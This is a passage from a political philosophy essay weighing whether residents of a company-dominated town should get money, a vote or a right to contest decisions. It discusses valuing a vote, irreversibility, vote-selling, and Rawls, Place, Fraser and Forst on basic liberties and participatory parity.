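| Value of a vote (*v*) | A | B | C | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | A |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | C |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 9.6 | B |

The best argument for this method is that councils can hardly avoid it. If a council considers only A and B and picks A, it acts as if a vote were worth less than 4, whether or not it writes down a number. Writing the number down at least lets other people disagree with it. The method also avoids the extreme results of a strict ranking, in which a slightly better appeals procedure could outweigh any amount of money.

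Rawls denied that there is always a rate at which we can exchange one human interest for another. Even someone who accepts such rates has reason to be wary of the figures in the table. The 0.6 matters as much as *v*. If a right to contest were worth less than half a vote, C would not be the best policy at any value of *v*. The formula also treats every unit of payment as equally valuable, but going from 4 to 6 may matter a great deal to a poor resident and hardly at all to a rich one.

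### Fixing first what is harder to reverse

Councils make mistakes, so they have some reason to prefer mistakes they can correct later. Under this rule, a council would consider whether residents who chose A could later get a vote, and whether residents who chose B could later get more money.

If the commitment model described earlier is right, the company has no reason to share power with people who can't threaten it, so residents who chose A might never get a vote. Residents who chose B might be able to vote themselves the missing 4. If they did this after three years, each of them would have given up 12. If next year's money is valued at 90 percent of this year's, as in the earlier example, B would then be better than A whenever *v* was above about 1.1. If residents could never raise the payment, B would be better only if *v* was above 4.

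It is far from certain that they could raise it. The vote in B covers the criteria, and a company that foresaw this would insist on excluding the payment. If the vote did cover the payment, the company could threaten to leave, as it did when the council first chose among the policies. That threat would be much weaker if the company had already built an expensive data centre in the town. So the rule favours B only if the vote covers the payment and the company can't easily leave.

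Some material losses are also permanent. A small child who doesn't get enough to eat may never fully recover, even if voters double the payment when she is ten. In a town where 4 isn't enough to feed a family, the rule could favour A for the same reason that it favours B in a comfortable town.

The main objection is that being hard to reverse doesn't make a loss serious. If the council cuts down the oldest tree in the town, nobody can put it back, but saving the tree wouldn't justify leaving children hungry. The council still has to judge how much each loss matters, which it hoped the rule would let it avoid.

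### Who sets the value of a say

So far *v* has been the same for everyone, but residents could easily disagree about it. Suppose a vote is worth 1 to each of 60 residents and 10 to each of the other 40. The average is 4.6, so a council that adds up everyone's benefits will choose C, which is worth 876 in total, compared with 860 for B and 800 for A. But if residents vote on the policies, A will win, because it is the best of the three for each of the 60.

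The company shouldn't set the figure, since it has an interest in the result. It would understate how much residents care about voting if it mainly wanted control, and overstate it if it mainly wanted money, because B lets it keep 600 instead of 200.

Economists could try to measure *v*. In the experiment described earlier, people gave up at most 15 percent to control a bet. If residents would give up the same share of a payment of 8 for a vote, *v* would be 1.2 and A would be the best policy. But a bet is a poor guide to the value of a vote. And if researchers ask how much residents would pay for a vote, poor residents will give low figures because they don't have much money, however much the vote matters to them.

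The residents could decide how much a say is worth, perhaps by voting on the three policies. They would then have a say before the council had decided whether to give them one. This lends some support to Forst, because it suggests that even a council that favours A needs an acceptable way of choosing it. Residents might still vote for A rather than B, and agree to reconsider in five years. Their position would then differ from that of people on whom the company had imposed A, even though the payments would be identical.

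### Whether people may sell their say

Residents who value a vote differently might also want to choose individually. The company could offer 8 to anyone who gives up her vote and 4 to anyone who keeps it.

In *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, Place (2025) defends a similar kind of choice for workers. He writes as a political liberal, someone who thinks a state should use its power only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their idea of a good life. Some people care a lot about having a voice at work, while others would give up some of that voice for higher pay. Place quotes a delivery courier who admits that his work is technically dull but enjoys seeing different people and streets every day. The researcher who interviewed couriers like him called their sense of autonomy an illusion. Place objects that a state that banned such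 jobs would force one idea of good work on people who don't share it.

Place therefore thinks workers may accept a workplace that gives them no say in exchange for higher pay or other benefits, provided the choice is genuine. It isn't if every available job is like that, and he worries that this could happen as more employers use AI to assign tasks and watch their staff. He proposes a social minimum, probably a basic income, so that people can afford to refuse. He also wants workers to have a right to a voice that they can opt out of, laws that let them contest algorithmic decisions, and support for worker-owned businesses.

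By this standard, the residents couldn't genuinely choose to sell their votes, because one company controls the town's loans, jobs and school places. If ten companies offered different mixtures of pay and control, Place's argument would be much stronger.

Selling a vote can also harm people who aren't part of the sale. Suppose being able to outvote the company is worth 5 to each of the 100 residents. One vote rarely changes the result, so each resident expects to keep nearly all of that benefit even if she sells her vote, and she might accept 1 for it. Once the company has bought 51 votes, it controls every decision. It has paid 51 for something worth 500 to the town, and the 49 residents who refused to sell have lost their protection and received nothing.

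Place could reply that opting out of a say differs from selling it to someone else. A resident who stays home on voting day slightly strengthens her neighbours' votes, but selling her vote to the company would weaken them. This reply works as long as people can opt back in. But if so many workers choose higher pay that employers stop offering jobs that come with a say, the next worker will no longer have the genuine choice that Place's argument requires.

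Rawls held that any agreement to sell or otherwise give up a basic liberty has no legal force, however rational and voluntary, and that even a large and lasting majority can't take a basic liberty away from everyone. He drew on Montesquieu's idea that each citizen's liberty is part of the public's liberty. Citizens can still promise to vote for a particular party, but the state won't enforce the promise, so residents who sold their votes to a company would be free to break the deal.

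Not every kind of say is a basic liberty, though. Rawls contrasted the basic liberties with a firm's right to advertise, which the firm can sign away by contract. He also left control of the means of production off his list of basic liberties, so he could probably accept much of what Place says about workers' voice in a company. A vote on who gets into the town's school is harder to treat as something a resident can sign away, because if she sold it, she would be selling part of her neighbours' control over a public school as well as her own.

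### Taking part as peers

The philosopher Nancy Fraser judges money and power by the same standard. In *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003), a debate with Axel Honneth, she asks whether social arrangements allow all adults to interact as peers, which she calls *participatory parity*. Poverty can prevent this, and so can institutions that treat people as inferior. In later work, Fraser added a third obstacle, political rules that deny people a voice.

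A clearly fails her test. Residents have plenty of money, but they can't take part as peers in decisions about their own town, and a larger payment wouldn't change that. C is better because a resident can challenge a decision and win, though she can only respond to criteria that someone else has written.

B gives everyone a vote, but Fraser would also ask whether residents can use it properly. If people who receive 4 have to work two jobs, they may never have time for a meeting. The company would also have 400 more each year than under A, which it could spend on campaigns to influence the vote. Rawls similarly thought that citizens in elections needed an equally effective voice as well as an equal vote, and he criticised the US Supreme Court for striking down limits on campaign spending in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The council could make B more acceptable on Fraser's test by limiting the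 company's campaign spending and paying people to attend meetings.

This avoids having to set a value for *v*, because the test doesn't add money and votes together. Each matters for whether people can take part, and a surplus of one doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of the other. But the test is less helpful for judging whether shares are fair. Suppose 4 is enough for every resident to take part as a peer, and the company can't buy the result. B then passes, even though each resident is 4 short of a fair share.

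Forst could object to that shortfall more easily. In *First Things First* (2007), he rejects both Fraser's approach and Honneth's, which explains injustice as a failure of recognition. Forst accepts that injustice takes many forms, but he thinks all claims of injustice rest on a basic demand that others justify social arrangements to the people who live under them. Residents who had a vote and enough to live on could still ask the company to justify keeping the other 4.
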